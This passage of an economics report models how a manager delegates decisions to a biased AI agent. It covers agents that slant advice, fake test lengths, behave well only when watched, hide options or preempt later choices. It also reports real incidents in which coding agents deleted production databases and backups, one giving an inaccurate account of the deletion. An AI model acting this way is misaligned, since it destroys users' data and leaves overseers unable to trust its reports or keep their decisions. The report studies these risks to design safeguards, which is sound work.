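Sharing control always improves the advice, but it is best only when a lies between 0.20 and about 0.34. The manager should delegate both decisions when a is below that range, as in Dessein's model with one decision, and keep both when a is above it. The range widens as the link between the decisions gets stronger, from 0.22–0.29 at λ = 0.2 to 0.19–0.39 at λ = 0.8.

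Alonso suggests that this may help explain why companies have struggled to decide who should control spending on information technology. Some have given control to a chief information officer, and others to the business units. This spending complements decisions about products, which the units usually make. If the chief information officer leaves those product decisions to the units, the units should report their technology needs more accurately.

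### Where the result fails

Everything above depends on advice being vague because the agent has a reason to exaggerate. Advice might also be vague because the manager has ten minutes to read a summary of a week's logs, or because some of what the agent knows is hard to summarize. Alonso proves that if the quality of advice is fixed, whatever its level, sharing control is never strictly better than both alternatives. If the advice is poor enough to justify delegating one decision, it is poor enough to justify delegating the other.

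Sharing control is also never the best choice for substitutes, where it makes the advice worse. In the example of code and servers, the manager loses 0.36 if she keeps both decisions or delegates both, and 0.46 if she splits them.

The third exception is an agent that wants less of everything than the manager does. In the example of the release and the testing with λ = 0.5, suppose a is −0.25, perhaps because the company rewards the agent for keeping costs down. This agent has a reason to understate θ, and its ranges must become longer towards 0 instead of shorter, so only a few can fit. If the manager makes both decisions, the agent's advice carries no information and she loses 4.00. If they share control, the agent can credibly distinguish values above about 0.79 from the rest, which removes half of the uncertainty and reduces her loss to 1.81. But she would lose only 1.00 by delegating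 both decisions. Alonso shows that sharing is never optimal with an agent of this kind.

The manager also has to account for the agent's control of the testing when she sets the release. If she instead assumes the testing will be what she would have ordered, she still responds to a report r with 2r, the agent's incentive to exaggerate stays at 25%, and she gains nothing from giving up control of the testing.

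A further doubt about AI agents is whether they will change their advice when their authority changes, as the arrangement requires. To do so, an agent has to work out how the manager will respond. The language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested mostly just added their bias to the state. Such a model may give the same recommendation about a release whether or not it controls the testing. If the manager knows the model's bias and can subtract it, she has no need to give up control and should keep both decisions.

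### Which of the company's decisions to split

The company with the web service splits both of these pairs between its agent and its manager. The agent rewrites the code and runs the tests, and the manager decides on servers and releases.

If the agent is rewarded for uptime, the model does not support splitting the decisions about code and servers between the agent and the manager. Such an agent wants more of both, and the decisions are substitutes, so the same party should make both. That should be the agent if a is below 0.25 and the manager if it is above.

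Testing and releases are complements, so the existing split could be good, as it was for the agent rewarded for new features. That agent was biased toward more testing and a wider release. An agent rewarded for uptime is probably biased toward more testing and a narrower release, since releases cause outages. Alonso's model doesn't cover this case because it assumes the same bias on both decisions.

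However, his algebra extends to unequal biases, where a₁ is the agent's bias on the decision the manager is sure to keep and a₂ is its bias on the one she might delegate. If she decides both, the agent's incentive to exaggerate is the average, (a₁ + a₂)/2. If they share control, the incentive is a₁/(1 + λ(1 + a₂)).

Suppose the uptime agent has a bias of −0.2 on releases and 0.2 on testing. If the manager makes both decisions, the agent's biases average to zero and it has no incentive to misreport. An exaggeration that led to more testing would also lead to a wider release, which the agent is biased against. If she lets the agent decide on testing, it can understate the new version's value to hold back the release without giving up any tests. At λ = 0.5, its advice then leaves a third of the uncertainty instead of none. The company's division of decisions is therefore a mistake for this agent,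 even though the decisions are complements.

If an agent's biases on two complementary decisions differ in size but point in the same direction, a manager can get better advice by keeping the decision on which the agent is less biased and delegating the other. Alonso expects that delegating one of the decisions can always improve the advice on the other when the biases differ, but this fails here because the biases cancel out.

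If the agent is unbiased on the decision she keeps, with a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 0.2, the formula gives it an incentive to exaggerate of 0.1 when she decides both and zero when she delegates the disputed decision. Neither value depends on λ, so in this case the agent gives her better advice when she splits the decisions, even if they are substitutes.

### When several parties hold the information

In the cases so far, one agent has had all the relevant information. A company may instead run a separate agent for each service, each with only its own part of that information. Economists have studied this situation in firms with several divisions.

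In *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008) consider two division managers who each know the conditions in their own market. Each division does better if its product suits its market, and also if the two products are similar, because similarity saves costs. Each manager cares more about their own division than about the other. Either headquarters hears from both managers and makes both decisions, or the managers talk to each other and each makes their own decision.

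Putting headquarters in charge has a drawback when coordination matters a great deal. As coordination becomes more important, headquarters pays less attention to each market's particular needs, and the managers respond by exaggerating those needs more. When managers talk to each other instead, they have less to gain from exaggerating as coordination becomes more important, because each is keener to match what the other is going to do and so listens more closely.

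Suppose each manager puts 75% of the weight on their own division. When coordination and local fit matter equally, the managers' reports reduce headquarters' uncertainty to 7% of its original level, and the managers' uncertainty about each other's divisions to 12%. When coordination matters four times as much as local fit, the figures are 9% and 11%. Headquarters still receives better advice than the managers do, but the difference is smaller, and headquarters depends on that advice for both decisions. Alonso and colleagues find that if managers put less than 17/28 (about 61%) of the weight on their own division, leaving the decisions with them is better however important coordination becomes. Headquarters does better only when the managers are more biased than that and coordination matters enough.

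General Motors in the 1920s is cited as an example of coordination without central control. Alfred Sloan, its president, left the division heads in charge and in 1923 set up a committee where the divisions' engineers could exchange information.

In this model, as in the one with a single agent, advice improves when the listener responds to it more strongly. This also happens when headquarters takes over only one of the two decisions. Rantakari (2007) calls this partial centralization in a chapter of *Essays in Organizational Economics* that became the article *Governing Adaptation* (2008). Rantakari lets one division depend on coordination more than the other. Suppose mismatched products account for 80% of the weight in one division's losses and 50% in the other's. If both managers keep their decisions, the more dependent division adjusts its product by 0.67 for each unit of change in the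 other's local conditions. If headquarters takes over the more dependent division's decision, the adjustment rises to 0.76, because headquarters also considers the other division's losses from a mismatch.

The manager who has kept a decision therefore has less reason to exaggerate. If the other, centralized division depends enough on coordination, its manager's reports can improve too. The drawback is that both products end up closer to what suits the manager who still has control. Rantakari finds that the better information outweighs this drawback if the centralized division depends enough on coordination.

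Decisions can also be linked because the same facts matter to both, even if neither choice affects the value of the other. For instance, a traffic forecast might matter to both the server budget and the timing of a release. In *Authority and Specialization under Informational Interdependence*, Habermacher (2022) studies a principal with two such decisions and several advisers who each have imperfect information.

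Suppose one fact has a weight of 0.8 in the first decision and 0.2 in the second, and another fact has weights of 0.2 and 0.8. An adviser has a bias of 0.5 on the first decision and none on the second. If the principal makes both decisions, anything he tells her about the second fact also affects the first decision. His effective bias in reporting it is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, which may be enough to stop him from reporting it truthfully. If she delegates the first decision to him, what he tells her affects only the second, on which they agree, so he has no reason to mislead her.

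Habermacher calls this an indirect informational gain because it improves the decision the principal keeps, not the one she delegates. If enough advisers are like this one, she does best to delegate the disputed decision, provided she can find someone to make it whose own bias is not too large. That person doesn't have to be the adviser whose candour she wants. A company could let one agent make a contested choice about servers to get a straight answer about releases from another agent.

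As with the uptime agent, if an adviser is biased in opposite directions on the two decisions, that can be a reason to keep both decisions. A misleading report would help him on one and hurt him on the other.

Splitting authority can also reduce how much information anyone collects. Habermacher finds that when gathering information takes effort or money, someone who controls only one decision can expect to receive less of it in total, with more of it about the facts that matter most for that decision. An agent responsible only for testing might have little reason to record the traffic data that its manager needs to plan capacity. It could then give her honest advice about capacity without having looked into the question.

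## What the principal learns from a choice she has handed over

If the agent chooses before the manager does, rather than at the same time as in Alonso's model, she can learn from its choice. She may therefore gain by giving up even a decision she would have made better herself. *Delegation and Information Revelation* (Gautier and Paolini, 2007) studies a principal who delegates one decision in order to learn something she needs for the next.

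Suppose a new version of the company's software is equally likely to be safe (θ = 0) or risky (θ = 1), and only the agent knows which. Someone must decide how many extra weeks to test it, and then how many extra weeks to try it on a few customers before the full release. The manager would want no extra weeks of either for a safe version and one extra week of each for a risky one. The agent, rewarded for uptime, wants 0.6 weeks more than she does on both, so b = 0.6. Neither choice affects the value of the other, but the same fact matters to both. (The example and its numbers are worked out here from Gautier and Paolini's model.)

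Advice is useless in this case. When the version is safe, the agent wants a trial of 0.6 weeks. The manager would order no trial if she believed the version was safe and a one-week trial if she believed it was risky, and one week is closer to what the agent wants. The agent therefore calls every version risky, so the manager ignores its advice and chooses half a week for both safe and risky versions.

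If the agent controls the testing, it tests a safe version for 0.6 weeks and a risky one for 1.6 weeks. The manager sees how long the test ran, so she knows whether the version is safe or risky and sets the right length for the trial.

| Who decides | Loss on testing | Loss on the trial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager decides both | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Agent decides testing, manager sees it and decides the trial | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
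| Agent decides testing, manager decides the trial without looking | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Agent decides both | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

On the testing alone, she does worse by delegating (0.36 against 0.25). What she learns about the trial more than makes up for it.

### Why the agent does not pretend

An agent with a safe version could make it look risky by testing it for 1.6 weeks. The manager would then order a one-week trial instead of none, which would cut the agent's loss on the trial from 0.36 to 0.16. But the agent would lose 1.00 by testing for a week longer than it wanted. That is more than the 0.20 it would gain, so it doesn't pretend. An agent with a risky version has no reason to pretend either, since it would get less of both things it wants. When the agent only had to say "risky", it could tell the same lie without any loss.

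Economists call this a signalling game. In equilibrium, the agent makes its best choice given what the manager will infer, and her inferences are correct given how it chooses. There are usually many equilibria. In one, the agent tests for 0.6 weeks whatever the state, so the manager learns nothing and orders a half-week trial. An agent with a risky version would like to test for longer, but it doesn't, because the manager would take any length other than 0.6 weeks as a sign that the version was safe.

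That belief is hard to defend. In this equilibrium, an agent with a safe version loses only 0.01. Testing for 1.6 weeks would give it a loss of 1.00 whatever she concluded. Only an agent with a risky version could gain from testing that long, so if she saw 1.6 weeks of testing, she should conclude that the version was risky. The agent would then choose 1.6 for risky versions, and the uninformative equilibrium would no longer hold. This reasoning is the "intuitive criterion" of Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*. With two possible states, Gautier and Paolini prove that it eliminates every equilibrium except the one that reveals the state with the smallest loss to the agent.

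Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, report the objection that the criterion treats the agent's payoff in the suspect equilibrium as guaranteed, which is odd if that equilibrium is about to be rejected. The criterion is also weaker with three or more states, as Wolitzky (2024), in *Signaling Games*, shows for workers who use education to signal ability. Gautier and Paolini accept that with more states the agent may make the same choice in several of them, but argue that delegation is still useful if it reveals something.

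### How large the bias can be

With two equally likely states and two equally important decisions, delegating the testing is best when b is between 0.5 and about 0.71. Above that range, the manager loses too much on the testing. Below it, the agent can credibly tell her the truth, so she can keep both decisions and lose nothing. But between 0.25 and 0.5, an agent with a safe version would still prefer her not to know, and an equilibrium with uninformative advice also exists. If she expects uninformative advice, delegating the testing is worthwhile in this range too.

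Suppose the agent tells the truth whenever it credibly can. If fewer than about 15% of versions are risky, the principal already knows enough that she should not delegate the testing just to learn more, however large or small the bias.

The agent's bias can differ between the two decisions, as Gautier and Paolini (2000) allow in an earlier version of the same paper. Suppose it is 0.3 on testing and 0.8 on the trial. Advice still fails, but the manager's loss from delegating the testing is only 0.09. To learn about a decision on which the agent is badly biased, she should delegate a related one on which it is less biased.

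### When the agent distorts its choice

So far the agent has done what it liked best with the testing, but it can't always do so. If both parties give the trial 20 times the weight of the testing, and risky versions get 1.6 weeks of testing, the agent gains 4.00 on the trial by making a safe version look risky and still loses only 1.00 on the testing, so the manager can no longer infer anything from 1.6 weeks.

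The agent with a risky version then has to test for long enough that an agent with a safe version would not gain by imitating it. It tests for 2.6 weeks, a week more than it wants, because an agent with a safe version would lose 4.00 by doing the same. The manager is not misled, but the extra testing adds to her loss, which is 1.46. This is still far below the 5.25 she would lose by deciding both alone. In this example, the distortion begins once the trial has more than five times the weight of the testing.

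Distortion is a more serious problem when there are many possible states. Suppose θ can again be anything between 0 and 1, as in the earlier examples, with b = 0.1 and equal weights. The agent is then always tempted to exaggerate slightly. For its choice to reveal θ exactly, it must overshoot its own favourite in nearly every state, and it ends up choosing close to θ + 0.2 most of the time. The manager loses 0.038, which is better than the 0.062 she would lose by taking advice on both decisions but worse than the 0.020 from delegating both. The two-state example is therefore favourable, because the safe and risky versions are so far apart that the agent would lose a lot by faking.

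Limiting the agent's choice can reduce the manager's loss, but if the limit is too tight, she learns nothing from the choice. If she caps testing at 1.25 weeks, the agent chooses 0.6 for a safe version and 1.25 for a risky one, and her loss falls from 0.36 to 0.21. If she caps it at one week, the most she would ever want, the agent tests for one week in both cases, because one week is close enough to 0.6 that it is willing to test a safe version that long. She then learns nothing and loses 0.75, more than under any arrangement in the table. By Gautier and Paolini's formula, the best cap is about 1.05, but a cap that low also allows an equilibrium in which the agent always tests up to the cap.

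### When the manager learns too little

The gain disappears if she doesn't look at what the agent did, or if the facts behind the two decisions are unrelated. In either case she loses 0.61 and would have done better to keep both decisions. If looking itself causes a loss, that loss must be below 0.14 for any gain to remain.

Delegating the testing can be worthwhile even if the facts that matter for the testing and the trial are only partly related, as long as the relation is close. Suppose the state that matters for the trial matches the state that matters for the testing with probability q, and the agent doesn't yet know the trial state when it tests. The manager then loses 0.36 + q(1 − q), so delegating the testing is worthwhile only if q is above about 83%.

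The decision she has kept must also have enough weight. If the trial has less than 0.44 times the weight of the testing, better information about the trial does not make up for a biased choice on the testing.

The agent can also stop revealing what it knows if the later decision matters too little to it. In *Information Acquisition in Repeated Relationships*, Gautier and Paolini (2005) consider an organization that picks one of three projects twice. The agent, which knows the state, makes the first choice, and the manager makes the second. The agent likes project 1 best in both states. The manager wants project 1 in one state and project 2 in the other, and picks a safe project if she doesn't know the state. Suppose, for example, that the state is the one in which she wants project 2, and that the agent gets 3 from project 1, 2 from project 2 and nothing from the safe project. If it picks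 project 1, as it would in the other state, she learns nothing and picks the safe project, so it gets 3 in total. If it picks project 2, she learns the state and picks project 2 as well, so it gets 4. It therefore picks project 2. But if the later round matters less than half as much to the agent as the first, it picks project 1 and she learns nothing. With more rounds, the agent loses more by hiding the state.

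A more important later decision encourages honesty here but encouraged faking in the testing example, because the agent's incentive depends on whether it wants the manager to know the truth. In the state just described it does, since her ignorance leads to the project it likes least. In the testing example, an agent with a safe version of the software would rather she didn't know.

### Delegating to find out what kind of agent it is

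*Transferable control* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey, 2003) treats delegation as a way for the principal to learn whether she can trust the agent. The agent may be good or bad. Someone designs a project, and then the principal either goes ahead with it or stops it. A good agent is willing to design it the way she wants. A bad one prefers a design that benefits himself at her expense, even if she stops the project once she sees the design.

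Suppose, for illustration, that the project is worth 10 to the principal with a good agent and −40 with a bad one, that a selfish design loses her 5, and that the agent has a 30% chance of being bad. If she keeps the design decision, she learns nothing about the agent. Going ahead would give her 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5 on average, so she stops the project and gets zero. If she delegates the design and goes ahead only if it is cooperative, she gets 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 on average. This test is worthwhile if the probability of a bad agent is below G/(G + l), where G is the gain from a good project and l is the loss from a selfish design. In this example, the threshold is two thirds.

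Asking the agent whether he is good would not work, because a bad agent would claim to be good. The principal could promise a bad agent some control in return for admitting that he is bad, but she would have no reason to keep the promise once he had admitted it.

For the test to be informative, the bad agent must be able to keep what he gains from misusing his control. If the principal could overrule him the moment he misbehaved, he would behave well until the project went ahead. He must also gain more by misusing his control now than by having the project go ahead later. Aghion and colleagues show that this second condition puts a minimum on how much she should delegate. If full control over the design is worth 10 to a bad agent and the project is worth 4, she has to delegate at least 40% of the design, because with less he would pass the test by behaving well.

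### Reading an AI agent's record

A company whose AI agent does the routine work alone has a record of how long the agent tested, which files it rewrote, and how often it undid its own changes. By the reasoning above, a manager deciding whether to release a version could use this record, and might trust it more than the agent's recommendation. For example, long testing is evidence that a version is risky if the agent would have spent less time testing a safe one.

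The principal has to read the record of what the agent did, because a summary written by the agent is just more advice, which it can slant without penalty. The record also has to concern the same facts as the decision she has kept. She can learn something about a release from how the agent tested that version, but probably nothing from how it reworded the error messages.

It is less clear whether an AI agent loses much by faking, because the loss that matters is measured by the agent's own objective, not the company's. If neither its training nor its instructions give it a reason to avoid unnecessary tests, it can run them to make a version look risky and lose nothing, even though the company pays for the computing. Routine subtasks are also less important than releases by design, and this is the situation in which the agent had an incentive to fake. Having many subtasks may discourage it.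 With the trial at 20 times the weight of the testing, the agent lost 1.00 by faking one choice and avoided a loss of 4.00, but if it had to fake ten such choices to be believed, it would lose 10.00.

For the same reason, I doubt that good behaviour on small tasks is strong evidence that an agent is safe to trust with large ones. A badly motivated agent would gain little by misusing a small task and may gain a lot by being trusted with a release, so it would pass Aghion and colleagues' test.

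Wolitzky describes a model by Denti (2021) in which the observer must make an effort to see what the other party did. In equilibrium, a badly motivated agent that behaves well only when someone is checking must sometimes behave badly. If it always behaved well, the observer would stop checking, and the agent would then stop behaving well. As checking gets easier, the agent behaves badly less often.

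Watching can also make the record less informative. In a model of experts who want to appear able, the economist Andrea Prat finds that an expert whose actions are visible may ignore what he knows and do what people expect of an able expert, which makes his decisions worse and less revealing of his ability. An AI agent whose developers reward it for work that looks competent to a reviewer might do something similar, for example by running the standard tests on a version it has reason to think needs unusual ones.

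The manager also needs to know the agent's bias to interpret the record, since 1.6 weeks of testing could mean a risky version or a very cautious agent. If she knows the bias, she may not need the record, because she could subtract the bias from the kind of advice given by the language models Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested.

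## How an agent's earlier choices limit the decisions left to the principal

The agent's earlier work can inform the manager, but it can also preempt part of a decision she has kept for herself. If she controls the release, for example, the agent's work may change which release is best for her, rule out releases she could have chosen, or determine which ones she hears about.

### When the first choice changes the best second choice

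In Alonso's model, the agent sets the testing and the manager sets the release at the same time. Suppose instead that the agent tests first and the manager sets the release after seeing how much testing it has done. To isolate the effect of the order, suppose also that both know θ is 1, even though the manager would then do best to make both decisions herself. The agent's bias is still a = 0.25, and the decisions are complements with λ = 0.5. This calculation uses Alonso's payoffs but is not in his paper.

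The manager prefers a level of 2 for both the release and the testing, and the agent prefers 2.5. If they choose at the same time, the release is 2.17 and the testing is 2.33. As before, her control of the release restrains the agent's testing.

If the agent goes first, it can influence the manager's choice of release. She adds half a unit to the release for each extra unit of testing. The agent also wants a larger release, so it tests the full 2.5, and she chooses a release of 2.25. Her loss, compared with getting 2 of both, rises from 0.083 to 0.188. It would have been 0.250 if she had let the agent decide both, so keeping the release decision reduces the loss by only a quarter.

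Once the agent has done that much testing, she would also lose 0.250 if she insisted on a release of 2, so choosing 2.25 isn't a mistake.

Going first has the opposite effect when the decisions are substitutes, such as rewriting code and buying servers. With λ = −0.5, the manager wants 0.67 of each and the agent wants 0.83 of each. If they choose at the same time, the agent expects her to buy only 0.5 of servers and makes up for it by rewriting 1.0. If the agent goes first, it rewrites only 0.83, because rewriting more would lead her to buy fewer servers, which it doesn't want. Her loss falls from 0.083 to 0.021.

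| Order of choices | Manager's loss, complements (λ = 0.5) | Manager's loss, substitutes (λ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the same time | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Agent first | 0.188 | 0.021 |
| Manager first | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Agent decides both | 0.250 | 0.083 |

In general, letting the agent decide first multiplies the principal's loss by (1 + λ)², which is above 1 when the decisions are complements and below 1 when they are substitutes.

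This rule assumes that the agent has the same bias on both decisions. More generally, the result depends on whether the agent likes the response its choice provokes. The uptime agent has a bias of 0.2 on testing and −0.2 on releases. If it tests more, the manager releases more widely, which it dislikes, so it restrains its testing when it goes first. At λ = 0.5 the manager's loss falls from 0.053 to 0.013, even though the decisions are complements.

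### When the first choice removes options

So far the manager could still choose any release she liked, but an agent can also take options away. Suppose she has kept the decision about server capacity and wants 0.5, while the agent wants 0.6. If the agent may sign supplier contracts and signs one with a minimum purchase of 0.6, she will buy 0.6. If the agent can set the minimum at the amount it prefers in every state, she loses as much as if she had delegated the purchase.

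The agent usually gives something up when it limits the principal's choices. If forcing her to buy x more than she wants also reduces the agent's payoff by x², the agent will stop halfway, at 0.55.

Economists have studied this kind of constraint most closely in government borrowing. *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit* (Persson and Svensson, 1989) considers a conservative government that wants low public spending and knows that a government wanting more will replace it. By cutting taxes and borrowing instead, it leaves its successor with debts to repay and less money to spend. The successor's spending is then between the levels that the two governments would have chosen.

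The conservative government also loses by doing this, because taxes are too low now and too high later. Pettersson Lidbom (2000) explains in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt* that it borrows more than its successor would like only if it is "stubborn", meaning it cares more about the level of spending than about the harm from badly timed taxes. A government that wants high spending has the opposite incentive, so it raises taxes and pays off debt to leave its thriftier successor with money available and get it to spend more.

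Pettersson Lidbom tested this on 277 Swedish municipalities over seven elections between 1976 and 1994. Right-wing governments that were certain to lose power had 15% more debt than if they had been certain to keep it, and left-wing governments had 11% less. These results fit Persson and Svensson's model better than Alesina and Tabellini's, in which governments disagree about what to spend money on and both sides borrow more when they expect to lose.

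The evidence is indirect, because nobody recorded how likely each government thought it was to lose. Pettersson Lidbom estimated this from election results and from how often power changed hands in each municipality. Four earlier studies had found no systematic evidence that governments use debt in this way.

An earlier choice can have a similar effect without removing any option. *Preemptive Policy Experimentation* (Callander and Hummel, 2014) models an office holder who expects to lose power and therefore tries a new policy that he would otherwise have left alone. His successor can still choose any policy, but she now knows how one of them turns out. The paper shows that she keeps that policy if the result is close enough to what she wants, because the results of untried policies are uncertain.

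An agent that is allowed to run trials has the same power. If it tests one database supplier thoroughly and ignores the others, the manager can still choose any of them, but she will probably choose the one she knows works. The trial leaves her better informed, and may well leave her better off, but the agent decided which supplier she would learn about.

### When the agent decides which options the principal sees

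The manager may not even know who the other suppliers are. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) studies an agent that picks one project from several, where the principal can check the chosen project but doesn't know what else was available. The principal decides in advance which projects to permit. The original example was a competition authority that reviews mergers. It sees only the merger a company proposes, which is the most profitable one the company expects to be approved.

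Suppose the agent has found two suppliers. The first is worth 1 to the manager and 9 to the agent, and the second is worth 5 to her and 4 to the agent. If she accepts anything better than nothing, the agent will propose the first. If she insists on at least 3, it will propose the second, but she will get nothing if only the first supplier exists.

In an earlier version of the paper, Armstrong and Vickers (2008) prove that if the agent sometimes has a choice of projects, the principal should refuse some proposals that would benefit her. She should be stricter about projects the agent likes a lot, and about agents that have more projects to choose from.

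One of their examples shows how much the manager can gain. Each option is worth between 0 and 1 to the agent and between −1 and 1 to the manager, with every value equally likely and the two values independent. The number of options is random, with an average of μ. The best rule permits an option worth u to the agent only if it is worth at least μu/(4 + μu) to the manager. The table gives her average gain under that rule, as calculated for this report.

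| Average number of options | She accepts anything that benefits her | She uses the best rule | She sees every option and picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

If the principal accepts any plan that benefits her, extra options hardly help her, because the agent uses them to find a plan that is better for itself. When an AI agent can draft fifty plans in a minute, she therefore has a strong reason to be strict about which ones she accepts.

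The best rule requires the principal to know how much the agent gains from each option, but with an AI agent she may have little idea. She loses little by ignoring the agent's gains. With ten options on average, a flat minimum of about 0.56 still gives her 0.69.

Sticking to the best rule is harder. With ten options on average, there is an 8% chance that nothing meets its standard, compared with less than 1% if the principal accepts anything beneficial. When the agent reports finding nothing acceptable, she will be tempted to relax the standard. An agent that expects this has no reason to offer anything better.

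The principal may also need to be more lenient if the agent has to work to find options. In a version of the model with costly search, Armstrong and Vickers find that she may do best to permit some projects that harm her, because the agent would otherwise put too little effort into searching.

### Incidents with AI agents

In early 2026 Alexey Grigorev, the founder of the course platform DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help move another of his websites to Amazon's cloud service. His plan, which he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, was to take several small steps and leave the important one, switching the main web address to the new version, until everything worked.

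Claude advised him not to put the new site on the same infrastructure as the course platform. According to Tom's Hardware, he decided that keeping separate setups wasn't worth the trouble or the cost. He managed both the site and the platform with Terraform, a tool that can create or destroy an entire setup from a written description.

The agent was supposed to remove duplicates, but it erased the live system, including a database with years of course records, because a small setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify which parts were real (Fortune, 2026). It also erased the snapshots that Grigorev had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data in about a day.

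Grigorev had kept the decision that looked important, and for that day he had nothing to switch over to. As a safeguard against this, Terraform first lists the changes it would make and carries them out only after a second command. Grigorev writes that he let the agent run both commands instead of going through the list himself.

Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev, describes the cause as a chain of small decisions that each sounded reasonable. Some of them were his own. He had put both sites on one setup, which made a routine clean-up far more dangerous. A manager who delegates a task because the stakes are low has to notice when her own decisions raise them.

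In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a user's database. The user told Fortune (2025) that he had relied on the agent's account of the deletion, which turned out to be wrong, and that he should have challenged it. So even after the deletion, he was deciding what to do based on the agent's report.

Backups did not help much in another case in April 2026. In lifeof_jer's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a company founder reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its volume-level backups with one command that took nine seconds.

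It isn't always clear whether an agent caused a loss. In October 2026 the Tom's Hardware article *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described the loss of a finished season of a Swedish competition show. Sources for the newspaper Aftonbladet blamed an AI agent with access to the server, but the broadcaster TV4 blamed "the human factor".

None of these accounts gives evidence of an agent trying to restrict what a person could decide later. The economic models explain why a biased agent would preempt a decision on purpose, while these cases look like accidents. The person loses options either way, but the remedies differ because an agent that makes mistakes won't work around a safeguard the way a biased one might.

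### How common such failures are

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collects complaints from users who had delegated work to agents. The researchers used a language model to sort 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. The model identified 6,623 failures, which the paper divides into 23 categories.

In 4.2% of the reported failures, the agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking. In another 0.8% it went beyond its role, as when it started rewriting the text for a user who had wanted only recommendations. In 11.5%, the agent departed from the expected course of the work, such as a plan the user had approved. Only 1.2% were complaints that the agent had asked for permission when it should have gone ahead.

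These are shares of complaints, so they do not measure how often an agent preempts a decision in ordinary use. They are also a poor guide to which failures are most common. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users which failures they had encountered, the answers did not correlate with the frequencies on Reddit.

The same users rated how serious each kind of failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to expect the more serious kinds to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61. Acting without asking was among those they rated both serious and hard to notice. However, only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, and their ratings of how noticeable it would be were guesses that nobody tested.

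A manager who waits for visible trouble before restricting an agent may often act too late, because she might not learn that an option is gone until she tries to use it.

### How small permitted steps settle a large decision

An agent can preempt a decision through a series of steps that each look minor. Suppose the manager will choose between two database suppliers, A and B, next month. The two are equally likely to be the better choice, and the better one is worth 10 more. Before she chooses, the agent may rewrite code, and each rewrite uses a feature that only B offers. To use A, she would have to undo every rewrite, at a cost of 1 each.

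After ten rewrites, choosing A would gain her nothing, even if A turned out to be better. She still has the authority to choose, but the agent has already determined the outcome. This can happen without the agent preferring B, because B's features may have been the easiest way to finish each task.

Deciding separately for each step whether to review it won't prevent this. There is a one-half chance that she will want A, so she loses 0.5 on average from each rewrite. If she loses 0.7 by reviewing one, as in the earlier example of stakes, no single rewrite is worth reviewing, even though she loses 5 on average from all ten.

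Even reviewing all ten would be a mistake, since she would lose 7. She needs one review, before the first rewrite, to tell the agent to write code that works with either supplier. If she can't foresee the problem, she can have the agent stop and ask once she would lose a total of 2 by undoing its steps. She would then lose 1 on average from the rewrites already done and 0.7 from the review, or 1.7 in all.

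The total effect of an agent's choices on a decision is harder to track than the effect of a single choice, because someone has to recognise that ten rewrites spread over a month all bear on the same decision. An agent with a full record of its work might be good at this, but a biased agent has a reason to keep its estimate low.

### Remedies

Making the agent's steps reversible is the obvious protection against lost options. A backup makes a step reversible only if the agent can't delete the backup too, so someone other than the agent should control it. Many easy steps can also take a lot of work to undo, as the rewrites show. And people may come to depend on a change before anyone decides whether to keep it. Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End* makes this point about government programmes, where groups with an interest in an experiment form faster than evidence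 about whether it works. A company that lets its agent test a feature on customers may find the feature just as hard to withdraw.

Reversibility also changes what the agent gains by going first. If the agent and the manager can both keep revising their choices until neither wants to change, they reach the same outcome as if they had chosen at the same time. This cuts the manager's loss from 0.188 to 0.083 for the release and the testing. For code and servers, it raises her loss from 0.021 to 0.083, because the agent no longer has to accept the effect of its rewriting on her purchase.

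Staging means the agent prepares a change without carrying it out. Mittal and colleagues suggest that for consequential or vaguely described tasks, an agent should first show the user a trial run of the whole job. This works better than having the user approve small steps one at a time, because the user can see where the steps lead. But Grigorev's case shows that staging does nothing if nobody reads the plan, and complaints about agents that departed from the expected course show that reading it may not be enough. The system should carry out exactly the plan the person approved and stop if anything has changed.

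Withholding a permission from an agent protects the principal's options more reliably than telling the agent not to use that permission. Yet when Mittal and colleagues asked people how they would prevent a failure from happening again, the most common answer, at 36%, was to change the agent's instructions. Of the failures on Reddit, 13.0% consisted of an agent ignoring an explicit instruction.

The manager can also choose who decides first. If she sets the release before the agent starts testing, she chooses her preferred level of 2, and the agent tests 2.25. Her loss is 0.063, a third of what it would be if the agent went first. With substitutes and the same bias on both decisions, she should let the agent go first, because she then loses 0.021 instead of 0.063.

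The example assumes that the principal knows θ, which leaves out a disadvantage of going first. In practice, she would have to choose before she could learn anything from the agent's testing, relying only on its advice. At λ = 0.5, an error of e in her estimate of θ adds 3e² to her loss. If she could otherwise have learned θ exactly from the agent's testing, an error of about 0.2 is enough to cancel the advantage of going first.

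When an agent might hide options, the manager can require it to list alternatives, but Armstrong and Vickers find that this works only under demanding conditions. If she can check only the option she chooses, a list is no better for her than a rule about what she will accept. If she can check every option on the list and knows how many exist, she can demand them all and pick the best. But she rarely knows how many there are, and an agent that has to show three options can pad the list with two that are slightly worse than its favourite. Inventing a second merger proposal takes a company some effort, but an AI agent can invent alternatives with almost none. A manager who asks for three suppliers should therefore also say how they must differ, or get some of the names from somewhere else.

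## Asking for advice on several decisions at once

When an agent wants more than the manager does on two decisions, it has a reason to exaggerate both needs. If the manager asks only which need is greater, the agent can't exaggerate one without downplaying the other. Its advice on the pair can therefore be credible even when its advice on either decision alone would be worthless. The earlier rule for assigning separable decisions one at a time doesn't account for this.

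### Which need is greater

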